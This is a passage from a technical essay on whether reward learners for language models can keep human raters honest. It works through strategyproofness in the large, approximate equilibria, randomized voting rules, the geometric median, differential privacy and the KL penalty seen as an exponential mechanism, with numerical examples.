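For a rule that counts only first choices, the susceptibility with N other voters is about √(2/(πN)). For example, a voter might like A best, then C, then B, and expect each of the others to choose B or C with equal probability. If B and C tie, the rule picks B by alphabetical order, so voting for C instead of A makes C win. The formula gives the probability of such a tie, which is 2.5% with 1,000 other voters and 0.08% with a million.

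The averaging learner does badly on this measure. If a rater believes that every other rater will report −0.0005, the lie is certain to gain 0.4. Those reports still count as independent draws from one distribution, even though it has only one value. Voting avoids the problem because votes come in whole units, so any variation large enough to make a tie possible also makes it unlikely.

### Strategyproofness in the large

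Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, consider one distribution of reports at a time. They require that for every distribution in which each possible report has some chance of occurring, and for every ε > 0, honesty is within ε of optimal once the population is large enough. Averaging now satisfies the requirement, which excludes the belief that everyone reports −0.0005 because that belief makes all other reports impossible.

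The definition does not specify how large the population must be. Suppose only one rater in 1,000 has an opinion on the feature, with those opinions again distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and the rest report 0. With 1,000 other raters, the expected gain from the lie is about 0.09 instead of 0.007. The population would have to reach a million before the gain fell to 0.007. To estimate the gain in a real population, a developer therefore has to know something about how opinions are distributed in it.

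Azevedo and Budish designed the criterion for markets. A trader in a large market cannot move the price but still decides what to buy at that price, so they benefit from reporting honestly what they want. Raters, however, all get the same model. A rater who takes the model's behaviour as given gains nothing from any report, and so has no selfish reason to lie or to label carefully. The criterion also does little to help a developer choose a learner, since both averaging and the coordinate-wise median satisfy it in this example. Even a rule that chooses between two responses by whether the first got an even number of votes satisfies it, because in a large population that number is almost exactly as likely to be even as odd, however one rater votes.

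### Honesty as an approximate equilibrium

Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, ask whether one person could gain much by lying when everyone else reports honestly. If nobody can gain more than ε on average, honesty is an ε-Bayes–Nash equilibrium. One family of rules they study, which includes the averaging learner, chooses between two outcomes by comparing the sums of people's reported values. Honesty is an approximate equilibrium under these rules only if the difference between a person's values for the two outcomes varies from person to person and has a probability density.

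These rules need no randomness or payments, and they can pick the outcome with the highest welfare every time. The designer doesn't have to know the distribution of values to run them. The only requirement is that the raters' beliefs satisfy the conditions.

An ordinary equilibrium gives a rater no guarantee if even one other person deviates. Leung and Lui therefore also define versions in which honesty stays nearly optimal when a limited number of people report whatever they like. In the averaging example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 others deviate and the other 500 report honestly, with reports uniform between −1 and 1. The deviators can shift the total but cannot reduce the spread that the honest reports create, so the rater with weight 0.2 can expect to gain at most about 0.01 by misreporting.

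However, deviators can restore an incentive that a clear majority had removed. Suppose the population mean is 0.1 and 100 of the 1,000 others report −1 regardless of their views. The 900 honest reports add up to about 90, so the deviators slightly outweigh them and bring the total close to zero. The expected gain from the lie rises from almost nothing to about 0.007.

Coalitions have more influence than lone raters. Suppose 50 raters whose true weight is 0.2 all report 1, and 1,000 others are honest with mean 0. The false reports change the result if the others' total is between −50 and −10, which has a probability of about 29%. Each member's expected gain is 0.12, about 17 times what a lone liar could expect. Leung and Lui's strongest version also covers coalitions, up to a size fixed in advance.

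Honesty is often not the only equilibrium. In the earlier population where 60% of raters have weight 0.1 and 40% have weight −1, the mean is −0.34. If 1,000 raters expect each other to be honest, a single supporter has a negligible incentive to exaggerate, because doing so has practically no chance of changing the result. But exaggerating never hurts a supporter, and if everyone does it, the feature's level becomes +1 and welfare falls from 0.34 to −0.34. This happens once about 63% of the supporters report the maximum. As the share of supporters doing so approaches 63%, the sum of the reports nears zero, and each remaining supporter has more reason to exaggerate too.

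### A small gain against any reports

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, keep the strictest promise, that a voter gains at most ε whatever the others report, and obtain it by adding randomness to an ordinary voting rule. They first measure how far each outcome is from winning, by counting the ballots that would have to change for the rule to select it. Call this number D. With m outcomes, their rule selects each outcome with a probability proportional to

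max(1 − ξD, 0), where ξ = ε / (m(m + 1 + ε))

The ordinary winner has D = 0 and the highest probability. One voter can change any D by at most 1, and Birrell and Pass show that this changes an outcome's probability by at most ε/m. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no voter can gain more than ε by misreporting. An outcome that is 1/ξ or more ballots away from winning has zero probability.

Birrell and Pass give an example with 100 million voters, three outcomes and ε = 0.001, so 1/ξ is about 12,000 ballots. They conclude that an outcome that wins by at least 12,500 votes is certain to be selected. But if the vote counts first choices, moving one ballot from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes, so certainty requires a lead of about 24,000. With a lead of 12,500, the rule would select the runner-up about 32% of the time if the third outcome were far behind. A lead of 24,000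 is still only 0.024% of the vote, so the rule is certain to select the winner in all but extremely close elections.

The rule is much weaker with the numbers of raters that developers can recruit. With 1,000 raters, three responses and ε = 0.05, it is certain to select the winner only if the lead is at least 486 votes. With 100 responses, an outcome would have no chance of being selected only if it were about 200,000 ballots away from winning, so the choice with 1,000 raters would be almost uniformly random.

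Birrell and Pass also claim, too strongly, that a much smaller ε is useless. According to their theorem, if ε is below 1/(nm³), where n is the number of voters, every ε-strategyproof rule is a mixture of rules that depend on only one voter and rules with only two possible outcomes. A counterexample is the rule that picks voter 1's favorite outcome with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks the outcome with the most first choices. Nobody can gain more than ε from lying, yet with at least three outcomes and five voters the rule is not such a mixture. The proof covers only voters whose rewards are evenly spaced.

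A simpler argument supports their practical conclusion. Suppose a voter values a and b at 1 and c at 0. Ranking a first and ranking b first are equally honest, so switching between them can change the probability of c by at most ε. Suppose 600 of 1,000 such voters rank the outcomes a, b, c, and the other 400 voters rank c first. If 300 of the 600 switch to ranking b first, c goes from 200 votes behind a to 100 votes ahead of both a and b. A rule that always chooses the leader when it is at least 100 votes ahead must raise c's probability from 0 to 1 over these 300 switches, so ε must be at least 1/300. In general, if a rule always chooses the leader when the lead is a fixed share of the n votes, ε must be at least of order 1/n.

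### Softening the averaging learner

A reward learner can get a similar guarantee without randomness if the policy can set a feature's level anywhere between −1 and 1. Instead of jumping from −1 to +1 when the average report crosses zero, the level can rise gradually:

z = s × (average report), limited to the range from −1 to 1

The number s sets the steepness. A rater with a positive weight v can raise the average of k raters by at most (1 − v)/k, so the rater gains at most s · v(1 − v)/k, whatever the others report. This gain never exceeds s/(4k). If everyone is honest, the learner loses welfare only when the average is close to zero, and loses at most 1/(4s).

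With 1,001 raters and s = 20, no rater can gain more than 0.005 by lying, and the welfare loss is at most 0.0125. The rater with weight 0.2, who could gain 0.4 from the original learner in the worst case, can now gain at most 0.0032. The bounds on gain and welfare loss both approach zero as raters are added, provided that s grows more slowly than k. An exactly strategyproof learner cannot guarantee a loss below 0.5 on the same feature. Allowing small gains from lying therefore removes most of the worst-case loss that exact strategyproofness makes unavoidable on this feature, if the learner observes the reports exactly and raters tell the truth despite those small gains.

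When the model answers with the fitted probabilities, pooled learning already softens its response in this way, so a single rater gains little by exaggerating.

Under the original learner, exaggeration almost never makes a difference but occasionally makes a large one. Softening the learner makes every exaggeration benefit the rater a little whenever the level is strictly between −1 and 1. If all raters exaggerate as a result, the level again depends on how many like the feature and how many dislike it, and the welfare bound no longer applies.

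### The geometric median

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies another way to combine vectors: the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the reported vectors. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. In several dimensions, it behaves as if every voter pulled the result towards their own vector with equal force, and it rests where the pulls cancel.

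A report's pull on the geometric median doesn't depend on its distance, so plain exaggeration is useless. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the median where it is. Even a colluding minority has only limited influence on the geometric median, whereas a single voter can move an average anywhere.

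A voter can still gain by pulling in a different direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this gain as a ratio of distances, and call a rule α-strategyproof if the honest result is never more than 1 + α times as far from the voter's target as the result of a lie. In their simplest example, with three voters, the ratio is nearly 1.15. They prove that no finite α covers every case.

The worst cases have voters whose vectors lie almost on a line. The others then resist a move along the line only weakly and a move away from it strongly. The points that one voter can reach form a flat ellipsoid, and an honest pull towards the target can lead to a point on its surface far from the closest one. If the resistance is Λ times as strong in one direction as in another, the geometry of the ellipsoid gives a largest possible factor of

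(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

This is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100.

Their theorem for many voters assumes that the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. With enough voters, there is a high probability that no combination of target and lie gives a factor much above 1 + α, where α depends on the distribution. Adding voters does not bring α down to zero if the distribution is stretched along some directions.

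A large ratio can correspond to a small gain, because the ratio doesn't measure how far the result moves. A single voter among V others can shift the result only by a distance of the order of 1/V, so a voter can improve by a large factor only if their target is already about that close to the result. For example, a lie might reduce the distance from 0.005 to 0.001, which is a fivefold improvement but a reduction of only 0.004.

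El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry more about what happens if everybody lies. The best lie moves a report closer to the line along which the others already disagree. This polarises the reports further, which strengthens the incentive to lie again. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that voters could end up ignoring every dimension except the most divisive one. The rule is also easier to manipulate when voters care most about the polarised dimensions. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose rescaling the space before taking the median, so that pulls along polarised dimensions count for less.

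For reward learning, the theorem covers only raters who want the learned weights to be close to their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that raters care about the final policy. If the learner maximises the learned reward, moving a weight from −0.001 to 0.001 barely changes its distance from a rater's true weight but can switch the policy from a low level of that feature to a high one. The theorem is more relevant if the learner combines the feature levels that raters want, or if the policy responds gradually to the weights.

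### When a small gain still tempts

All these promises rely on raters not bothering to lie for a small gain. Birrell and Pass give three reasons to expect this. Lying may feel uncomfortable, working out a profitable lie takes effort, and a cautious voter may not pursue an uncertain benefit. The second reason is weak for the averaging learner, because the best lie is simply to report the maximum.

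The other reasons are weaker for a rater who cares about everyone the model will talk to. Suppose a rater would pay one cent to improve one user's answers by one unit of reward. With ten million users, an expected gain of 0.007 per user is worth $700 to this rater. The gain falls only with the square root of the number of raters, so getting its value below $1 would take almost half a million times as many raters. If the population mean is 0.1 instead of 0, the same lie is worth less than a tenth of a cent. An activist group therefore has little reason to manipulate a question unless opinion on it is balanced.

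The number of raters in the whole dataset can also be misleading, because only a few of them may judge any one topic. The language-model data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used contain about 136,000 comparisons from 2,387 people. If these were spread evenly over 1,000 topics, each topic would have about 136 comparisons. Even if each came from a different person, the expected gain from the lie on one topic would be about 0.019, nearly three times the figure for 1,000 raters. Specialised medical or legal questions may reach only a handful of qualified raters.

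Closely divided questions always leave some room for manipulation. *The Geometry of Manipulation* considers elections with at least four alternatives in which every combination of rankings is equally likely. If a rule treats the alternatives alike and is not close to a dictatorship, the probability that some voter can profit from lying falls no faster than 1/n³ as the number of voters n grows. The theorem shows only that this probability cannot fall exponentially fast. For 1,000 voters and four alternatives, its lower bound on the probability is below 10⁻³⁰.

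For the averaging learner, a single lie also does the least harm on close questions. The lie in the example works only when the honest average is between −0.0008 and 0. The two levels are then almost equally good for the raters as a whole, so the lie lowers average welfare by at most 0.0016. A coalition of 50 can overturn an average as low as −0.038 and lower average welfare by up to 0.076.

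## Can differential privacy make truth-telling nearly optimal?

Softening the averaging learner keeps the gain from lying small because one report can change the outcome only slightly. Differential privacy puts the same kind of limit on any learner. Computer scientists developed it to protect people whose data go into a published result. If one person's data barely change the result, the result reveals almost nothing about that person. McSherry and Talwar (2008) observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that a rater who can barely change the outcome also has little reason to lie.

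### From privacy to a limit on gains

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one rater's data. A learner is differentially private with parameter η if, for every such pair and every set S of outcomes,

Pr[outcome in S, given D] ≤ e^η · Pr[outcome in S, given D′]

With η = 0.1, changing one rater's data can raise the probability of an outcome from 0.200 to at most 0.221.

The limit on gains follows in two steps. A rater's expected reward is an average of rewards weighted by these probabilities, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, lying can multiply it by at most e^η. Honest labelling already gives the rater some expected reward R, which is at most 1. Therefore

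gain ≤ (e^η − 1) · R ≤ e^η − 1

For η = 0.1, a rater can gain at most 0.105 by lying. The argument doesn't depend on what the rater wants, what the other raters report or how the rater lies, so it also covers the patterns of flipped labels that Kleine Buening and colleagues left out of their definition of strategyproofness.

Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, describe two further advantages of differential privacy. First, it gives some protection against collusion, because if j raters change their reports together, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^(jη). With η = 0.1, five colluding raters can each gain at most 0.65, but for seven the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Second, a weaker guarantee still holds when data are reused. If a developer trains two models on the same comparisons, each with parameter η, the two together have parameter 2η,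 whereas two exactly strategyproof rules can lose their guarantee when combined.

### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's general method for building private rules is the exponential mechanism. It selects each response y at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the response's score. If the score is the average reported reward W(y) of k raters, with rewards between 0 and 1, the probability is proportional to

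exp(ηk · W(y)/2)

One rater can change each W(y) by at most 1/k, which changes this expression by a factor of at most e^(η/2). The sum that normalises the probabilities also changes by a factor of at most e^(η/2), so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^η, the limit in the definition.

The mechanism usually selects a good response because bad ones have exponentially small probabilities. Suppose there are m responses. One whose welfare is more than x below the best has a probability of at most exp(−ηkx/2), and there are fewer than m of these. To keep their total probability below 5%, it is enough that

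x = (2/(ηk)) · ln(m/0.05)

For 1,000 raters, 2,000 responses and η = 0.1, x is 0.02 · ln(40,000), or about 0.21. If the raters are honest, welfare is within 0.21 of the best with 95% probability. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) gives a general bound on the expected loss, which comes to 0.46 here. Calculating the worst-case expected loss directly gives 0.10.

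An exactly strategyproof learner could do much worse on a problem of this size. If it receives finitely many labels, it must ignore them, and its welfare loss can be 0.9995. Even with exact reports, the loss can be 0.999 for a deterministic learner and about 0.25 for a randomized one.

However, the guarantee limits the difference between the mechanism's welfare and the best attainable welfare, not their ratio. If each of the 1,000 raters values a different response at 1 and everything else at 0, the best attainable welfare is 0.001, and the exponential mechanism chooses almost uniformly among all 2,000 responses. Its expected welfare is about half the best, because half the responses are worth nothing to anyone. If instead only one rater values any response, and values just one response at 1, the best attainable welfare is still 0.001, but the mechanism's expected welfare is only about 1/2,000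 of that.

### Gains much smaller than privacy requires

The bound e^η − 1 holds for every private rule. For the exponential mechanism applied to average reward, a rater can gain far less. Let u be the rater's true rewards for the responses and u′ the reported ones, both between 0 and 1. As the report moves gradually from u to u′, the rater's expected reward changes at the rate

(η/2) · [Cov(u, u′) − Var(u)]

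Here the covariance and the variance refer to a response drawn from the mechanism's current distribution. Let A be the average absolute distance of u from its mean. The covariance is at most A/2, because u′ stays between 0 and 1, and the variance is at least A². The bracket is therefore at most A/2 − A², which never exceeds 1/16, so

gain ≤ η/32

A rater with two responses can come close to this limit. Suppose the rater values a at 0.5 and b at 0, and the two tie when everybody is honest. With 1,000 raters and η = 0.1, reporting 1 for a raises its probability from 0.500 to 0.506. The rater gains 0.003, about a thirtieth of the privacy bound.

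The table applies both bounds to 2,000 responses.

| Raters | η | Gain allowed by privacy | Gain under the exponential mechanism | Welfare loss, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | no useful bound |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 1 | no useful bound | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

To keep both the gain and the loss below 0.01, a developer would need about 213,000 raters under the privacy bound, but only about 6,600 under the tighter one.

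The tighter bound assumes that the learner receives an honest rater's rewards exactly. If the learner has to estimate them from labels, and the estimates are also between 0 and 1, the bound rises to η/4, or 0.025 for η = 0.1, however poor the estimates are.

### The KL penalty as an exponential mechanism

Standard language model training aims at a version of the exponential mechanism, although choosing among all possible responses seems impractical. *Private Rank Aggregation in Central and Local Models* (Alabi, Ghazi and colleagues, 2021) studies the private aggregation of rankings, where the mechanism's running time grows with the number of possible rankings. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible rankings of 20 items, and a language model has vastly more possible responses than that.

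The usual penalty for diverging from a reference model π₀ is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the learned reward is the raters' average W, the objective of a policy π for one prompt is

Σ_y π(y) W(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the standard solution, in which

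π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(W(y)/β)

This is the exponential mechanism with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model. The exponents match when 1/β = ηk/2, so

η = 2/(kβ)

With 1,000 raters and β = 0.02, η is 0.1. The weighting doesn't affect the privacy argument as long as the reference model was not trained on the same raters' data. The limit of η/32 also applies here and equals 1/(16kβ). A rater can gain less by lying when the penalty is stronger or there are more raters.

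The reference model also makes the welfare guarantee usable. If the mechanism started from a uniform distribution over the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, the formula for the loss would give 22 on a scale where nothing can exceed 1. Now suppose that a share p of the reference model's answers have welfare of at least w. With 95% probability, the penalised policy's answer then has welfare of at least

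w − β · ln(1/(0.05p))

If one in 2,000 of the reference model's answers is as good as the best, the loss is again at most 0.21. If only one in a million is, the loss is at most 0.34. A policy trained this way may not find excellent answers that the reference model almost never gives.

### What breaks the equivalence

The value η = 2/(kβ) depends on each rater moving the average by at most 1/k, which requires clipping every rater's rewards to a range of 1. Without clipping, η has no upper limit. A range of 1 is narrow on the Bradley–Terry scale, since a rater with a reward gap of 1 still chooses the worse response 27% of the time. A range of 5 could represent a rater who chooses the better response 99.3% of the time, but it would also multiply η by 5.

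Pooled training breaks the condition too. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a and b once, and 999 choose a. The fitted reward gap is ln 999, or 6.9. If one of the 999 switches to b, the gap falls to ln 499, or 6.2. That change of almost 0.7 is about 350 times the 0.002 that the argument allows. The rater gains almost nothing by switching, because the model will hardly ever answer b in either case. But when β = 0.02, the probability of b changes by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so privacy fails completely. In other cases, one rater's influence can also matter for incentives. If only one rater compares pairs that differ in caveats, that rater alone determines the fitted weight on caveats. A developer could avoid both problems by estimating a reward function for each rater separately, clipping it, and then averaging.

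Cho and Sun note that sampling exactly from π is typically infeasible because the normalising sum in its formula runs over all possible responses. Developers instead train a network to approximate π, and a proof about the exact solution doesn't automatically apply to the approximation.

Publishing the model's weights destroys privacy but doesn't necessarily give raters a reason to lie. A single answer is a random draw, but the weights determine the exact probability of every answer. Anyone who has the weights of both models can compute β · ln(π/π₀), which equals the average reward up to a constant for each prompt. If they also know every other rater's rewards, they can subtract those to recover the remaining rater's. Even without the weights, collecting 100 independent answers raises the privacy parameter from η to 100η. The limit on gains from lying still holds, because a rater's expected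 reward depends only on how often the deployed model gives each answer. The limit fails if someone runs the published model so that it always gives the most probable answer, because a single report can then change which answer that is.

### Every report is nearly optimal

Nissim and colleagues object that a private rule makes every report nearly optimal, not just the true one. A rater therefore loses almost nothing by lying or labelling at random. They also show that lying can be a dominant strategy. In their example, a seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between two prices, and each buyer's reported valuation affects the choice. A buyer who reports a low valuation always makes the low price slightly more likely. If every buyer does this, revenue can fall to half of what it could have been.

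The same thing can happen to raters. Suppose 600 raters value response a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 400 value b at 1 and a at 0. With honest reports, a has welfare 0.06 and b has welfare 0.40, and the exponential mechanism with η = 0.1 selects b almost every time. A rater who prefers a gains at most about 0.001 by reporting 1 instead of 0.1, but doing so always raises the probability of a, so it is a dominant strategy. If all 600 exaggerate, the reported averages become 0.60 and 0.40, the mechanism selects a more than 99.99% of the time, and true welfare falls to 0.06.

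This is a serious objection to relying on privacy alone. The welfare guarantee holds only if raters report honestly, and here a rater still gains by lying, however slightly. Privacy keeps that gain small, so the dislike of lying that Birrell and Pass rely on may be enough to keep raters honest, but only evidence from raters can show whether it is.

### Making the truth strictly better

Nissim and colleagues add a penalty for lying. Their model has a second stage, in which people react privately to the outcome, for example by choosing which of several new schools to attend. With high probability, the rule uses the exponential mechanism. Otherwise, it picks an outcome at random, regardless of the reports, and requires each person to react in the way that would suit them if their report were true. A person who lied about where they live might have to attend a distant school.

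If this second procedure runs with probability q and lowers a liar's expected payoff by at least c, honesty is strictly best when qc is at least 2η, because 2η exceeds the most a liar can gain from the exponential mechanism when η is below 1. In a large population, a developer can make both q and η small, and the total welfare loss is of order √(ln k/k). But the constants are large. With 2,000 equally likely outcomes and a loss of 0.1 from the wrong reaction, the bound falls below 1 only with more than nine million raters. Choosing the second procedure's set of outcomes well can reduce this number.

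Raters of a shared language model have no obvious private reaction. A developer could create one by occasionally giving each rater a personal model tuned to that rater's own labels. This would discourage raters from misstating which answers they prefer, but not from exaggerating how strongly they prefer them. The theorem requires any two types of rater to react differently to at least one outcome, but a rater who values a at 0.1 and one who values it at 1 want the same personal model if both value b at 0. Only a choice involving something else they value, such as money, would distinguish them.

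According to Leung and Lui, Huang and Kannan showed in 2012 that suitable prices make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while keeping it private. But charging raters for their influence has the practical drawbacks of any VCG scheme. Leung and Lui suggest verifying a few people's reports and punishing liars. They have in mind facts such as income, age and address, and a developer has no comparable way to verify a rater's tastes.

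### Raters who value privacy

Some raters may lie to hide their opinions rather than to change the model. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) discusses this problem, which David Xiao had raised earlier. Differential privacy leaves a small risk of exposure and also reduces the benefit of an honest report. If the risk outweighs that benefit, a rater who cares about privacy will lie even under an exactly truthful rule.

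Chen and colleagues subtract the harm from lost privacy from each person's reward. They assume this harm is very small if the outcome would have been about as likely whatever that person had reported. For a choice between two candidates, a majority vote with enough random noise then makes honesty optimal. For any fixed value of the noise, if a false vote wouldn't change the winner, the voter is indifferent between lying and honesty, even counting privacy. If a false vote would change the winner, an honest vote gets the voter the candidate they prefer, and with enough noise this benefit exceeds the privacy harm. Adding noise by reducing η makes decisive votes rarer, but it reduces the expected privacy harm even faster.

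The method relies on majority voting already being strategyproof, so it also has the welfare losses of a majority vote. For more general choices, Chen and colleagues need payments, as in VCG.

Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2018), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, pay people for honest data. An analyst fits a linear model to people's answers and pays each person according to how well their answer agrees with everybody else's. Let p be the prediction for that person from the others' data, and q the prediction the analyst would make from the person's own report. The payment is

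a − b(p − 2pq + q²)

For positive b, this is highest when q = p. If everyone's answers come from the same underlying model and the others are honest, a person's true answer is their best guide to what the others' data will predict. In the private version of the scheme, honesty is an approximate equilibrium for most participants. As the population grows, the fitted model becomes accurate and total payments approach zero, assuming there is no fixed cost per participant.

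The payments cannot be fully private, because a payment that barely depended on a person's own report could not reward honesty. Cummings and colleagues therefore require each person's report to have little effect on the published model and on everyone else's payments, but they exempt the person's own payment.

The assumption of a single underlying model is a serious problem when raters disagree. A rater who knows they hold a minority view would expect a higher payment for reporting the majority view. The scheme therefore suits questions with a common answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error, better than questions of taste.

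### One comparison or all of a rater's comparisons

Private reward learning often protects only a single comparison, which is too little to discourage a rater who makes many comparisons from lying. If each comparison has privacy parameter η, a rater who changes all n of their comparisons can change probabilities by a factor of up to e^(nη). With η = 0.1 and 57 comparisons per rater, as in the language-model data of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the parameter for the whole rater is 5.7, and the bound on the gain from lying is about 300 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A parameter of 0.1 for the whole rater would require less than 0.002 per comparison.

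Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, examine what this costs. They start with randomised response, a method that flips each label with a fixed probability before the learner sees it. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan had shown in 2024 that it is nearly optimal for protecting single comparisons. To protect all n comparisons of a rater, the method must keep each label with probability

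e^(η/n) / (1 + e^(η/n))

For η = 0.1 and one comparison per rater, the method keeps 52.5% of the labels. The error bound for the reward parameter is 20 times as large as without privacy, so the same accuracy takes about 400 times as many comparisons. For 57 comparisons per rater, the method keeps only 50.04% of the labels, and the error bound is multiplied by about 1,140 instead of 20. The additional comparisons reduce the ordinary sampling error by a factor of only √57, or about 7.5, so a developer using this method would do better to discard all but one comparison from each rater.

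Zhang and colleagues propose a different algorithm, AUP-RLHF, which trains the reward model in small steps. At each step, it averages the updates computed from each rater's comparisons, removes outliers, and adds noise. The table gives the published error rates for k raters, n comparisons per rater and d features, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The rate for randomised response applies when n is large.

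| | Error in the reward parameter |
|---|---|
| Randomised response | d√n/(η√k) |
| AUP-RLHF | d√d/(ηk√n) |
| Lower limit for any private method | d/√(kn) + √d/(ηk√n) |

The rate for AUP-RLHF presumably describes only the error added by privacy. It cannot be the total error, because when kη² is much larger than d, it falls below the first term of the lower limit, which is ordinary sampling error. If so, the added error falls as 1/k, whereas under randomised response it falls only as 1/√k. Alabi and colleagues find the same difference for rankings, where error falls as 1/k if a trusted party holds the votes and as 1/√k if voters keep their rankings to themselves.

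In experiments on controlling sentiment and writing summaries, AUP-RLHF did better than other methods that protect all of a rater's data. But the theory assumes that all raters share one reward parameter. If a minority has different preferences, its updates will differ from the majority's, and removing outliers might exclude those raters.

Cho and Sun protect the prompt and the two responses as well as the label, because a prompt may contain a user's medical history. They make only the reward model private and derive the policy from it, which causes no further privacy loss. They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual suboptimality. In experiments with the Gemma-2B-IT language model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, their method outperformed existing private methods at every privacy level they tried. Their guarantee covers one record at a time, so a rater who contributes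 57 records would again have a privacy parameter 57 times as large.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cho and Sun present truthfulness as a result. McSherry and Talwar's argument still implies a limited form of it whenever a reward model is private for whole raters, because a policy derived from that model is equally private. AUP-RLHF uses a weaker version of privacy that allows the main inequality to fail by a small probability δ, which raises the bound on the gain from lying to e^η − 1 + δ. For η = 1, a value at which private learning is much more accurate, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no protection against lying. To get honest labels from privacy alone, a developer therefore needs a much smaller η or a proof, like the one for the exponential mechanism, that a rater's actual gain is far below the general bound.

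## How does the choice of welfare objective change the price?

Most of the losses described so far are losses of average reward. A developer might instead want to do as well as possible for the worst-off rater, or to keep the model close to what each rater asks for. The price of strategyproofness, meaning the value a developer gives up by ruling out profitable lies, depends on the goal. It is at least as high for the worst-off rater as for average reward, but it is zero when the goal is to minimise the total distance between the model's behaviour and the raters' wishes on a single scale.

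### One lottery, several measures

The impossibility proof used raters who each have a different favourite response and share a second choice, b. In the earlier version with five raters, a favourite was worth 1 to its rater, b was worth 0.99 to everyone, and all other responses were worth at most 0.03. The table compares b with random dictatorship, which deploys each favourite with probability 1/5. For Nash welfare, the product of the raters' rewards, the table gives the fifth root (the geometric mean) so that all rows are on the same scale.

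| Objective | Response b | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.99 | 0.212 |
| Lowest expected reward of any rater | 0.99 | 0.212 |
| Expected reward of whoever ends up worst off | 0.99 | 0.012 |
| Geometric mean of expected rewards | 0.99 | 0.212 |
| Expected geometric mean of rewards | 0.99 | 0.028 |
| Average shortfall from the rater's favourite | 0.01 | 0.788 |

With k raters, the figures of 0.212 approach 1/k as b's value approaches 1. The lowest reward after the draw approaches 0, because every possible draw leaves at least one rater with almost nothing.

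The second and third rows differ only in whether the minimum comes after or before the average over the lottery. If uᵢ is rater i's reward from the response drawn, then

minᵢ E[uᵢ] ≥ E[minᵢ uᵢ]

The right measure depends on how the developer runs the lottery. If one draw settles the whole model, four of the five raters get a model they dislike, and the right-hand side describes the worst-off. If the developer draws a new rater for every prompt, each rater's average over many prompts approaches 0.212, and the left-hand side is the better description. Average reward is the same either way, so only a developer who cares about the worst-off has a reason to prefer drawing a new rater for every prompt.

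Neither version satisfies the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, the usual justification for adding up rewards. Suppose one rater values response A at 1 and response B at 0, and a second rater values them the other way round. Taking the minimum last gives a coin toss between A and B a score of 1/2, but gives A and B each a score of 0. Society would then prefer the toss to both of its possible results, which violates the axioms of expected utility. Taking the minimum first gives this toss 0, but gives 1/2 to a toss between a response both raters value at 1 and one both value at 0, even though each rater finds the two tosses equally good.

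For non-negative rewards, random dictatorship gives every rater at least 1/k of what their favourite policy would give them. It therefore guarantees at least 1/k of the best attainable value for both the lowest expected reward and the geometric mean of expected rewards. No strategyproof learner can guarantee more for the lowest expected reward. Suppose each of k raters has a different favourite, which they value at 1, and values everything else at 0. At least one rater gets their favourite with probability at most 1/k. By the earlier rescaling argument, this probability can't change if that rater's value for it falls to a small ε. The rater then expects at most ε/k, although a policy that nearly always deployed their favourite could give every rater almost ε.

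The objectives are affected differently by agreement among raters. Suppose raters fall into types with shares pₛ, and each type has a different favourite but the same second choice. Random dictatorship gives a rater of type s an expected reward of about pₛ. Across raters, these rewards have an average of about Σₛ pₛ², as before, a geometric mean of about ∏ₛ pₛ^pₛ, and a minimum of about the smallest share.

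| How 1,000 raters divide into types | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 400, 300, 200, 100 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 997, 1, 1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

Near-unanimity almost eliminates the price for average reward, but a single dissenter is enough to keep it high for the worst-off.

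### Looking worse off than you are

A rater can also manipulate a learner that maximises the lowest reward. In the earlier MaxMin-RLHF example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the responses are a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (3/4, 0). Rater 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2), and rater 1 reports (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

| | Rater 1, true | Rater 1, reported | Rater 2 | Minimum, both honest | Minimum, rater 1 lying |
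|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Response b | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The lie makes a look worthless to rater 1, so the learner switches from a to b and rater 1 gains 1/4.

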